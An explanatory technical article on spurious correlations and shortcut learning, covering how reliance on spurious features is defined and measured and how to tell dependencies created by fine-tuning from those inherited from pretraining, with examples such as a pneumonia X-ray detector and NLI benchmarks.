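# Spurious correlations created by fine-tuning, and the limits of contrived benchmarks for studying them

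## What a spurious correlation is and how reliance on it is measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task and need not hold elsewhere. A common example is a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. People mostly photograph cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model can sort the training pictures quite well by the colour of the ground, but it will then call a cow in the desert a camel. The animal's shape is a core feature, one that bears on the correct answer to the task as its designers intended it. The colour of the ground is a spurious feature, and a decision rule that uses it is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues grouped such failures under the term "shortcut" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

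Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on data for a particular task, can easily introduce these correlations. The data often come from a few sources, and the differences between those sources can happen to correlate with the labels.

### A pneumonia detector and two hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. They started with DenseNet-121, an image classifier whose weights (the millions of adjustable numbers inside it) had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This broad first round of training is called pretraining. They then trained the network further on radiographs labelled with a diagnosis, which is called fine-tuning.

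Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over the N training examples as small as possible:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an image, y_i its label, f_θ the model, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The formula doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones. If a mark in the corner of the film predicts the diagnosis, using the mark lowers the average loss, which is the only quantity ERM minimizes.

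The X-ray study predates low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that uses fewer resources and is now common with large language models. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while B and A of rank 8 hold 16,000 in total. This limits how much training can change the model, but the objective is usually still the average loss, so training still favors shortcuts that lower it.

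In the radiographs, the pneumonia label was correlated with the hospital. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana University's network. Some of that gap was a real difference in disease, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Some of it probably came from the labelling, because Mount Sinai counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

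Zech and colleagues trained one network on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn patient with the disease above a randomly drawn patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When they scored the two original hospitals separately, it reached 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. A good part of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart rather than detecting disease. A rule that ignored the image and ranked each patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

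Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps of its activity highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. These heatmaps came from the hospital network, although retellings tend to link the token to the pneumonia detector, as *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) does. We can only infer from the pneumonia detector's scores that it also used the hospital.

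Networks trained on images from a single hospital scored 0.725 (NIH) and 0.756 (Mount Sinai) in Indiana, so the pooled network did no worse there than they did. Its shortcut mostly inflated its score on images from the hospitals it was trained on. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so all the external scores are rather imprecise.

### Three readings of "spurious"

A metal token in a chest X-ray shouldn't count as evidence of pneumonia, but the reason why is less settled, and the literature uses "spurious" in at least three senses.

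The most sweeping is statistical. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that in language understanding every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. For a yes-or-no label y and any feature x_i, such as the presence of one word, they require

p(y | x_i) = 0.5

so that all the information lies in how features combine. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word does go with praise, but a competent reader knows that it also turns up in sarcasm and under negation, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

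They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose that a person who writes examples throws away a draft with probability r_i whenever feature x_i occurs with the label that feels wrong for it. Among the surviving examples with the feature, the share with the favoured label is then 1/(2 − r_i) where it should be one half. With r_i = 0.2 that comes to 0.556. More data from the same people will not bring the figure back to one half; it only makes the bias easier to detect. The test statistic is

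z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

with p̂ the observed share and n the number of occurrences, and a share of 0.556 gives a z of about 1 with 100 occurrences and about 11 with 10,000. Gardner and colleagues ran a three-label version of the test on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The two words with the strongest signal for "neither" were "for" and "to".

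The causal reading turns on a what-if: would the right answer change if the feature changed and nothing else did? Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write Z for whatever should not matter and X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

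Replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in "tasty Mexican food" should not change the predicted sentiment. Veitch and colleagues describe two ways Z and the label can be correlated without either causing the other. In confounding, a common cause influences both, and in selection, the rule for admitting examples to the dataset depends on both. The radiographs are a case of confounding because the hospital determines both which token is placed on the patient and which patients are imaged.

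*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that neither of these two readings implies the other. In one example, 90% of the sentences about pizza are favourable and 90% of those about sushi are unfavourable. The word "pizza" is then highly informative, yet swapping it for "sushi" leaves a sentence's sentiment unchanged. In another example, four sentences appear equally often, in which the food "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" or "wasn't disappointing". Half of the sentences with "great" are favourable, and so are half of those with "wasn't". No single word is informative about the sentiment, but swapping "great" for "disappointing", or "was" for "wasn't", reverses it.

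On the task-relative reading, whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the model is for. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and recorded each paper's reasons for objecting to a correlation. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it; a paper could be counted under more than one reason. Only 12 papers used a causal definition, although "spurious" means "non-causal" in statistics. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects the developer's or user's expectations. They add that no model can generalise to every possible distribution, so objecting that a correlation fails to generalise is incomplete without specifying which distributions the model should generalise to.

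Researchers with competing views of spurious correlations agree that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the problem being studied. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful if the aim is just to classify film reviews, but misleading if the aim is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst choose Z and say that what counts as spurious depends on the problem. Eisenstein's central claim is that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

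### Umbrellas, "never" and ducks

The hospital token is an easy case, because every reading gives the same verdict on it. Other features are harder. (Gardner and colleagues make their claim for language only, but their test would give the same result on pictures.)

| Feature and label | Statistical reading | Causal reading | Task-relative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital token, pneumonia | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious for anyone who wants a diagnosis |
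| Umbrella, rain | Spurious | Depends on which way one puts the what-if | Fine for judging the weather in a street photograph, poor where people carry parasols |
| "Never", contradiction | Spurious | Not spurious, since the answer hangs on the word | Partly spurious if the model has to work on text of another origin |
| Water background, duck | Spurious | Spurious | Useful for a bird count on a reservoir, harmful in a farmyard |

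Suppose a model has to judge from a street photograph whether it was raining. Umbrellas are evidence of rain, but the simple what-if test treats them as spurious because opening an umbrella does not cause rain. The test is too strict here because the label causes the feature, since people open umbrellas when it rains. Veitch and colleagues call this the anti-causal direction, and their example is a film review whose text expresses a star rating. Eisenstein notes that in such cases one can reverse the test and ask whether the feature would change if the label did. Umbrellas pass this reversed test. Bell and Wang describe a related case in which the feature fails both tests but is still useful. The tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, yet a model that predicts tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

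Chest tubes are a medical example similar to the umbrella. Doctors use them to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and Zech and colleagues note that they appear frequently in the NIH images with that diagnosis. The disease causes the tube to be there, and the link may well hold in other hospitals. But a detector that looks for tubes could miss untreated patients, who are the ones an emergency department most needs to find. So a feature can pass the reversed causal test and generalise, and still be wrong for the detector's purpose.

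The most useful analysis for understanding "never" is in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022), which classifies features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. Negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For example, the premise that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time contradicts the hypothesis that it "will not grow", but if the "not" is blanked out, a reader can't tell what the label is. "Never" often works the same way, so a model should use the word, but only together with the rest of the example.

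A negation word is troublesome because it correlates with contradiction partly through its meaning and partly through crowdworkers' habits. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction tend to negate the premise. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that this association is absent from text written under more natural conditions. A model fine-tuned on the crowdworkers' sentence pairs learns the meaning and the habit together.

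A duck on a lawn is still a duck, and the Waterbirds benchmark likewise treats backgrounds as irrelevant to the kind of bird. Bell and Wang rightly classify this as a judgement about relevance. A warden who counts distant birds on a reservoir could reasonably decide otherwise, because the water at that site makes "duck" likelier and will continue to do so. Appealing to human vision doesn't settle the matter either. People use context when they recognise objects, as *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) observes, so a model that ignored backgrounds would be less like a person.

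A spurious correlation therefore has to be defined relative to a task. The causal what-if is the best way to apply that definition, because once somebody has fixed the task, asking whether changing the feature should change the answer settles most cases. The statistical reading is better for finding features to check than for deciding which are spurious, because if it flags "for" and "to" along with the metal token, it gives no way to tell which of them to worry about.

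### A correlation in the data and reliance in the model

A model trained on data that contains a spurious correlation may or may not use it. The model's reliance on the correlation is how much its output changes when someone adds or removes the spurious feature and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

A feature can correlate with the label in a dataset without a model relying on it. The simplest case is a model that cannot perceive the feature, such as a greyscale model given digits whose colour correlates with the label, an example from *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024). Bell et al. also assembled a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe in which the continent correlates with the class. A simple classifier on top of pretrained features could not predict the continent better than chance, so the correlation had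 no practical effect. In their account, the difficulty of a spurious correlation depends on how often the feature and label occur together, how easily the model can learn the spurious feature, and how easily it can learn the intended one. Counting over the data measures only the first of these. In MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs for inference, "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) notes that this does not show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word.

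Models also rely on spurious correlations to different degrees. Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs and compared words strongly correlated with a label to words weakly correlated with it. In a model fine-tuned on SNLI, the strongly correlated words raised the probability of contradiction by 12.5 percentage points and of entailment by 14.7. In a different model fine-tuned on RTE, another inference dataset, they raised the probability of entailment by 2.2 points.

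Zech and colleagues came closer to showing reliance, because they varied the correlation deliberately. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing the share of cases from each hospital. With 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on patients from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance. The drop in Indiana from 0.732 to 0.641 is less certain, since the confidence intervals overlap. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than any heatmap that the link between hospital and disease inflated the score.

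### Worst-group accuracy

Two measures of the problem are in common use. Worst-group accuracy begins by sorting the test examples into groups, each of which shares one combination of label and spurious feature. Ducks and hens, on water or on land, make four groups. For a group g with n_g examples,

acc_g(f) = (1/n_g) Σ 1[f(x_i) = y_i], summed over the examples in g

WGA(f) = the smallest acc_g(f) over all groups

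where 1[…] is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose that 95% of the test images follow the correlation, with ducks on water and hens on land, and that the model gets 98% of them right. The other 5% are counterexamples, and it gets 40% of those right. The average accuracy is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951

or 95.1%, which looks excellent. If ducks on land and hens on water both come out at 40%, the worst-group accuracy is 40%. (If they were equally numerous and came out at 20% and 60%, the average would not move and the worst-group accuracy would be 20%.)

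A model that ignores the background and gets 94% right in every group has a worst-group accuracy 54 points higher than the shortcut model's, but a lower average accuracy. Anyone who picks models by average accuracy will therefore pick the shortcut model, and ERM also favours the shortcut because it minimises average loss. The effect on the average can be very small when a group is rare. Researchers often train hair-colour classifiers on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues count 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training images. A model could misclassify every one of them and lose less than one percentage point of average training accuracy.

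The measure has its own weaknesses. Someone has to identify the spurious feature in advance and label it so that the examples can be divided into groups. The worst group is usually small, which makes the estimate noisy. In the example above, only 50 of the 1,000 test images are counterexamples, so the standard error on an estimate of 40% is about 7 percentage points. A bad score also may not come from a shortcut, because the group may be hard for other reasons.

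Bell and colleagues have a way to check for that. They train a second copy of the model with extra weight on the small groups, which discourages the shortcut, and compute

K = log [ P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ERM model) ]

A large K means that discouraging a model from using the shortcut helps. On the image benchmark NICO++, K was negative (−0.47), even though the best of 22 methods reached a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8%. The spurious correlation was therefore not the main reason the images were difficult.

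### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit goes after reliance directly. One takes an input, changes the spurious feature alone, and compares the two outputs. With s for the feature and y_s for the label that usually goes with it,

effect(x) = p(y_s | x with s) − p(y_s | x without s)

and the average over many inputs estimates the model's reliance on s. If a picture of a duck on water gets a probability of 0.97 for "duck" and the same duck pasted onto a lawn gets 0.55, the effect is 0.42. Worst-group accuracy compares different ducks; the edit compares a duck with itself, so it doesn't matter whether this one is hard to recognise. The edit also registers shifts too small to change any prediction, which accuracy misses.

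This works when the right answer should stay the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls such checks invariance tests and distinguishes them from sensitivity tests, where a minimal edit should change the answer. Deleting "never" is a sensitivity test. If the prediction changes, the model may be behaving correctly, so the edit cannot reveal over-reliance. For necessary features, Joshi and colleagues recommend the opposite procedure, which holds the feature fixed and varies the context to see whether the feature alone is enough to produce the prediction.

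Measured reliance on a spurious feature depends on how one varies the context around it. Joshi and colleagues tested word overlap, which correlates with entailment in the MNLI dataset. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on MNLI and tested it on sentence pairs that share most of their words although the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The model was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI and 56.2% of those from HANS, a challenge set built for this purpose. The HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI, so the lower score reflects both reliance on overlap and unfamiliar grammar, and it's hard to say in what proportion.

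The radiographs present a different obstacle, because removing the metal token would be easy but would leave other signs of which hospital took the image. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Removing every sign of the hospital would therefore mean altering most of the image.

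When Z cannot be edited cleanly, Veitch and colleagues give conditions that can be checked in ordinary data. If the label causes the features, an invariant predictor's outputs must have the same distribution for every value of Z among examples that share a label. If the features cause the label and a confounder links the label to Z, the outputs must instead have the same distribution for every value of Z across all examples together. The two conditions generally conflict, so the right one to check depends on the direction of causation. A model can meet the right condition and still change its answer when somebody changes Z.

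## Telling a dependency created by fine-tuning from one inherited from pretraining

Measuring reliance shows that a model uses a spurious feature, but not whether the model learned to use it during pretraining or from the fine-tuning data. The remedy depends on the source, because cleaning the fine-tuning data only prevents shortcuts the model would have learned from that data.

### Created, amplified, inherited and joint dependencies

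Fine-tuning creates a dependency when the pretrained model lacks it and learns it from a correlation in the new data. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with insect photographs in which every red admiral butterfly happens to sit on a flower. A pretrained model that can tell the insect from its surroundings may, after fine-tuning on these photographs, treat the flower as evidence of the species.

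Fine-tuning amplifies a dependency when the pretrained model has a weak version of it and the new data strengthen it. The CelebA portraits could easily do this, because 24% of the women in them are blond but only 2% of the men, according to *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024). If a pretrained model is already slightly more likely to predict "blond" when a portrait shows a woman, strengthening that tendency lowers its average loss on these portraits.

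An inherited dependency exists before fine-tuning and survives it. Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, masked a picture of a bird so that only its head and tail showed, and three models classified it correctly. When they uncovered a patch with a bird feeder, the fine-tuned model misclassified the picture, and so did a second model in which they had retrained only the final layer. A third model, trained from scratch (from random weights), still classified it correctly. Yang and colleagues trace the error to another bird class in the pretraining data, where such heads and feeders appear together. This is a single picture, chosen to make the point. Still, the model trained from scratch learned from the same bird photographs and ignored the feeder, so the other two probably didn't get the shortcut from those photographs.

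In the joint case, the model relies on features from both stages. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a duck classifier. Most of the ducks in the fine-tuning pictures are white, so the model learns to look for white plumage. It also uses the background, a shortcut it learned in pretraining. Both shortcuts fail for a brown duck on grass.

### Comparing three copies of the model

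To separate these cases, one measures reliance R on the same test inputs in three models. The first is the pretrained model. The second is a copy fine-tuned on the skewed data, and the third is a copy fine-tuned on the same task with the correlation removed. The change from the first to the second then splits into two parts:

R_skewed − R_pretrained = (R_skewed − R_clean) + (R_clean − R_pretrained)

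Suppose R is 0.05 in the pretrained model, 0.40 after fine-tuning on the skewed data and 0.08 after fine-tuning on the clean data. Of the total rise of 0.35, the correlation accounts for 0.32 and fine-tuning as such for 0.03. Made-up values for the other cases might look like this:

| Case | Pretrained | Fine-tuned, skewed data | Fine-tuned, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
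| Amplified | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Inherited | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Joint, background | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Joint, white plumage | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

A joint dependency takes two rows because each feature needs its own measurement. A single score for "reliance on irrelevant things" would hide that only the reliance on plumage came from the fine-tuning data.

Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, without the clean copy, can mislead because fine-tuning also changes many other things, including how confident the model is. Suppose the pretrained model is undecided on some input, and the spurious feature adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the label, log(p/(1 − p)). The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, an effect of 0.05. If fine-tuning then multiplies all the model's log-odds by four, the same feature raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.69, an effect of 0.19. The effect has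 nearly quadrupled even though the feature and the label were not correlated in the fine-tuning data. The clean copy would show much the same rise, so comparing the fine-tuned model with it would correctly attribute the rise to fine-tuning itself, not to a correlation in the data.

Skewed fine-tuning data can also preserve an inherited dependency that clean data would have mostly removed. For example, R might be 0.30 both before and after fine-tuning on the skewed data, but 0.05 in a copy fine-tuned on clean data. Comparing R only before and after fine-tuning would miss this effect.

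Accuracy before and after fine-tuning is even harder to interpret, because worst-group accuracy can fall without the model learning a new shortcut. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), fine-tuning lowered a model's worst-group accuracy on the class "can opener" from 75.0% to 68.0%. Average accuracy fell further, from 86.4% to 76.8%, so the gap shrank from 11.4 points to 8.8. The model may simply have become worse at recognising can openers.

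The two fine-tuned copies should differ only in the correlation, with the same number of examples, balance of labels, length of training and settings. Each also needs several runs. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT, an early language model from Google, five times on MNLI. Its accuracy on the HANS challenge set had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points across the runs, compared with 0.1 on ordinary MNLI test pairs. A difference of 0.03 between two single runs would therefore be weak evidence that the correlation had an effect.

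### When the pretrained model can't do the task

Many models have no output for the task before fine-tuning. The X-ray network of Zech and colleagues, for example, started from weights trained on everyday photographs and had no output for pneumonia. Tu and colleagues gave BERT a new final layer with random weights, so an R measured before fine-tuning would mostly reflect those random weights.

Some models can attempt the task without fine-tuning. OpenAI's image model CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. A text generator can attempt the task from an instruction or from a few examples in the prompt, if the spurious feature and the label are uncorrelated in those examples.

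For other models, the best substitute is a linear probe, which involves freezing the pretrained network and training only a new final layer on data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. If the resulting classifier still relies on the feature, the reliance must come from the frozen network's representations. This does happen. Earlier studies found that retraining the last layer on balanced data was enough to improve worst-group accuracy in networks pretrained on labelled images, but *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) found that it was not enough for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), removing spurious features from the frozen representations improved the worst-group accuracy of linear classifiers trained on them.

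A low worst-group score from a probe is still ambiguous, because the frozen network may represent the core feature poorly. A counterfactual edit is again the better measure. If even the probe can't do the task, R_skewed − R_clean remains a valid estimate of how much reliance the correlation added, but we can't tell whether the reliance left in the clean copy was inherited from pretraining or is a side effect of fine-tuning.

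### Why clean data can leave an inherited shortcut in place

*LEVI* uses a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of features, to argue that fine-tuning on clean data does not necessarily remove dependencies inherited from pretraining.

In its first lemma, the input is [x₁, x₂], where x₁ is spurious and x₂ is a feature that carries over to new settings. According to the lemma, a model trained on skewed data, starting from random weights and minimising its average loss, ends up with a nonzero weight w₁ on x₁. This is a little too strong as worded. If x₂ determined the label exactly, a fully trained least-squares model could put all its weight on x₂. The lemma holds only if x₁ carries some information about the label that x₂ lacks, as real spurious features often do.

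The second lemma comes from Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*. Suppose that the pretrained model has a nonzero w₁, and that the feature never appears in the fine-tuning data, so that every input is [0, x₂]. With squared loss, the gradient for w₁ on one example is

∂ℓ/∂w₁ = 2(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y) · x₁

and since x₁ is 0, so is the gradient. The weight w₁ keeps its pretrained value however long the training lasts. (A penalty on large weights, which many people add to the loss, would shrink it over time.) When somebody later shows the model an input that has the feature, the old weight acts on it as before.

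Roh and colleagues combine the two lemmas to cover a model that has both kinds of dependency. The pretrained model has a weight w₁ on x₁, and the fine-tuning inputs are [0, x₂, x₃], where x₃ is a second spurious feature. Because x₁ is zero in these inputs, fine-tuning leaves w₁ unchanged while adding a weight on x₃, and the resulting model uses both spurious features. Suppose the model learned in pretraining to add 0.5 to the score for "duck" when there is a pond in the background, and learned in fine-tuning to add 0.4 for white plumage. If a duck's shape adds 0.6, a white duck on a pond scores 1.5 and a brown duck in a farmyard scores only 0.6. The fine-tuned model can therefore do worse on unusual ducks than a model that was only pretrained or one trained only on the fine-tuning data.

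Roh and colleagues looked for this pattern in T5x, a language model from Google, which they trained to predict customers' ratings of books on Amazon and then tested on seven other kinds of product. The typical error (root-mean-square) was 2.03 stars for the fine-tuned model, 1.76 with only the last layer retrained, and 1.49 for a model trained from scratch. On film ratings for genres missing from the training data, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the one trained from scratch, at 1.27 against 1.29. The Amazon result fits the joint case, but Roh and colleagues did not vary a particular spurious feature there. They suspect that the pretrained language features are insufficient for recommending products, which could produce the same numbers without any shortcut.

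Xue and colleagues tested their lemma more directly, on neural networks. They trained a small image network to sort tigers and tulips into one class and leopards and tractors into another, then fine-tuned it on only tigers and leopards. After 400 passes through the fine-tuning data, the network still classified about 80% of tulips correctly. In other runs, they pasted half a tulip over some of the images in both classes during fine-tuning. Accuracy on tulips then fell to chance, while accuracy on tractors, which were still absent from fine-tuning, stayed fairly high.

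They also worked with a network pretrained on ImageNet that had learned to associate lighters with flames and Rhodesian ridgeback dogs with collars. For the lighters, they used an automatic tool to remove pictures likely to contain a flame, then fine-tuned the network on the rest. They report a parallel experiment for the collars.

| Accuracy | Lighter, no flame | Lighter, flame | Ridgeback, no collar | Ridgeback, collar |
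|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 13.9% | 76.9% | 27.4% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuned without the feature | 26.4% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuned with the feature mixed into all classes | 30.3% | 61.2% | 38.2% | 72.0% |

The gap for the collar is about 43 points before and after fine-tuning, as the lemma predicts, but the gap for the flame shrinks from 63 points to 17. Many features share the same weights in a deep network, so training on flameless pictures can also change the response to flames. Much of the narrowing also came from the model getting worse at lighters with flames, and lighters without flames may be harder to recognise for other reasons. The lemma is therefore best taken as a warning that clean data may leave an inherited shortcut in place, and measuring R is the only way to find out whether it has.

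Other work supports this. *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman et al., 2022) studies biases that survive fine-tuning, and Xue and colleagues cite it for the claim that biases can do so. Wang and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal to study the shortcuts of CLIP itself. Tests like CounterAnimal and the later SpuriVerse, a benchmark drawn from the errors of pretrained models, fill in only the first of the comparison's three columns.

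The lemma also complicates the clean copy, because one can remove a correlation either by deleting every example that has the spurious feature or by making the feature equally common under every label. The choice should matter little if the pretrained model doesn't rely on the feature, but it matters a lot if the shortcut is inherited. Suppose R is 0.30 in the pretrained model and 0.40 after fine-tuning on the skewed data. If deletion leaves the clean copy at 0.30, the correlation seems to have added 0.10, but if balancing brings the clean copy down to 0.02, it seems to have added 0.38. Balancing is the better control for measuring the correlation's effect, because it can keep the feature at its original frequency and change only its link with the label. But it also trains the model to ignore the feature, so researchers should report R_pretrained next to the difference and explain how they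 made the clean data.

For features that belong to the task, such as negation or word overlap, fine-tuning on balanced data doesn't bring a model's baseline reliance on the feature near zero. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on sentence pairs with high word overlap, where overlap had no correlation with the label. The model still did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the right answer was entailment. Reliance that remains in a clean copy may therefore come from a lack of varied examples rather than from a shortcut inherited from pretraining.

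### What pretraining protects against

A large and varied pretraining set might be expected to make a model resistant to the quirks of a small fine-tuning set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that it protects against a different problem. They start from logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no labels, and assume that the fine-tuning inputs vary only in some directions of the feature space. Call the set of those directions W. If gradient descent runs until it converges, the final weights are

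ŵ = w*_W + proj_{W⊥}(w_init)

The first term lies within W and depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the component of the initial weights orthogonal to W, which fine-tuning does not change. Pretraining affects the model only through w_init, so it determines the model's output on inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data but has no effect on inputs that vary in the same ways as that data.

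This extends the lemma of Xue and colleagues. An inherited weight on a feature that never appears in fine-tuning survives because it lies outside W. Good pretraining can't prevent the model from learning a correlation in the fine-tuning data, because that correlation lies inside W. The theorem assumes that training converges fully, but people often fine-tune large models briefly, and the starting weights may then still matter inside W.

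To test the idea on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet. In one version, they added a colour tint that was correlated with the label in the training images but not in the test images. In another, they left the training images alone and tinted the test images at random, so the tint was unfamiliar but not misleading. They fine-tuned CLIP and a second pretrained model on each version, and trained the same architecture from scratch. Models that are more accurate on ordinary images tend to be more accurate on altered ones too, so they fitted a line that predicted a from-scratch model's accuracy on the altered images from its ordinary accuracy. They measured how far the pretrained models lay above that line, which is called effective robustness.

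The pretrained models were well above the line with the unfamiliar tint but almost exactly on it with the spurious tint, even when Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the bias. The spurious tint is a very clear case of a created dependency, because the experimenters chose which tint went with which label after pretraining. Pretraining on an enormous dataset gave no special protection against it. However, the tint is artificial and probably much easier to learn than most accidental features.

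Evidence from natural images is weaker. Of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, none did more than 1.8 points better than expected on ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected in the same way, while some did far better than expected on sketches. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. But these models also gained little on the ImageNet-V2 pictures that looked least like ImageNet, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the new test set may just contain harder pictures. If so, the result is weak evidence about spurious correlations.

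Language models seem at first to contradict the theory. Tu and colleagues tested models on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, where guessing scores 50%. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the smaller pretrained BERT scored 62.5% and the large version of RoBERTa 77.1%, while a BERT trained from scratch, without pretraining, scored 49.9%. These models are old and small (the larger BERT has 340 million parameters), but Tu and colleagues' explanation for the gain could apply to any model.

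Tu and colleagues noticed that MNLI isn't perfectly skewed. Its 393,000 training pairs include 727 counterexamples, in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the answer is not entailment. They sorted the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with those with the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and after they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't lower accuracy. So pretraining had helped the models learn from a few counterexamples, and most of that benefit disappeared without them.

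The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard they are. Tu and colleagues ran a parallel test on a dataset of 364,000 question pairs from Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Only 247 pairs contain exactly the same words and differ in meaning. On a challenge set of such pairs, called PAWS, the smaller BERT scored 36.1% and the large RoBERTa 39.5%, no better than the 40.6% of the BERT trained from scratch. When they fine-tuned models on the challenge sets themselves, the models soon reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, even with all 11,990 training examples. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates, while PAWS pairs are longer and their meaning depends on subtle differences in word order.

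Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider these results consistent with their own, since a model that generalises well can learn more from a few counterexamples. That explanation is plausible, but the two studies measure different things. The pretrained BERT was far better at ordinary MNLI pairs than the one trained from scratch (84.5% against 67.9%), and Tu and colleagues did not correct for this difference, as a measure of effective robustness would. Some of the gain on HANS may therefore just reflect a better model. In either case, varied counterexamples do more than a larger pretrained model to protect against a skewed fine-tuning set.

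The length of fine-tuning also matters. In Tu and colleagues' runs, BERT's average accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs stopped improving after about five passes through the data, but its accuracy on the counterexamples rose until about the tenth. Someone who stops training when the average levels off will therefore measure more reliance on word overlap than they would after longer training on the same data.

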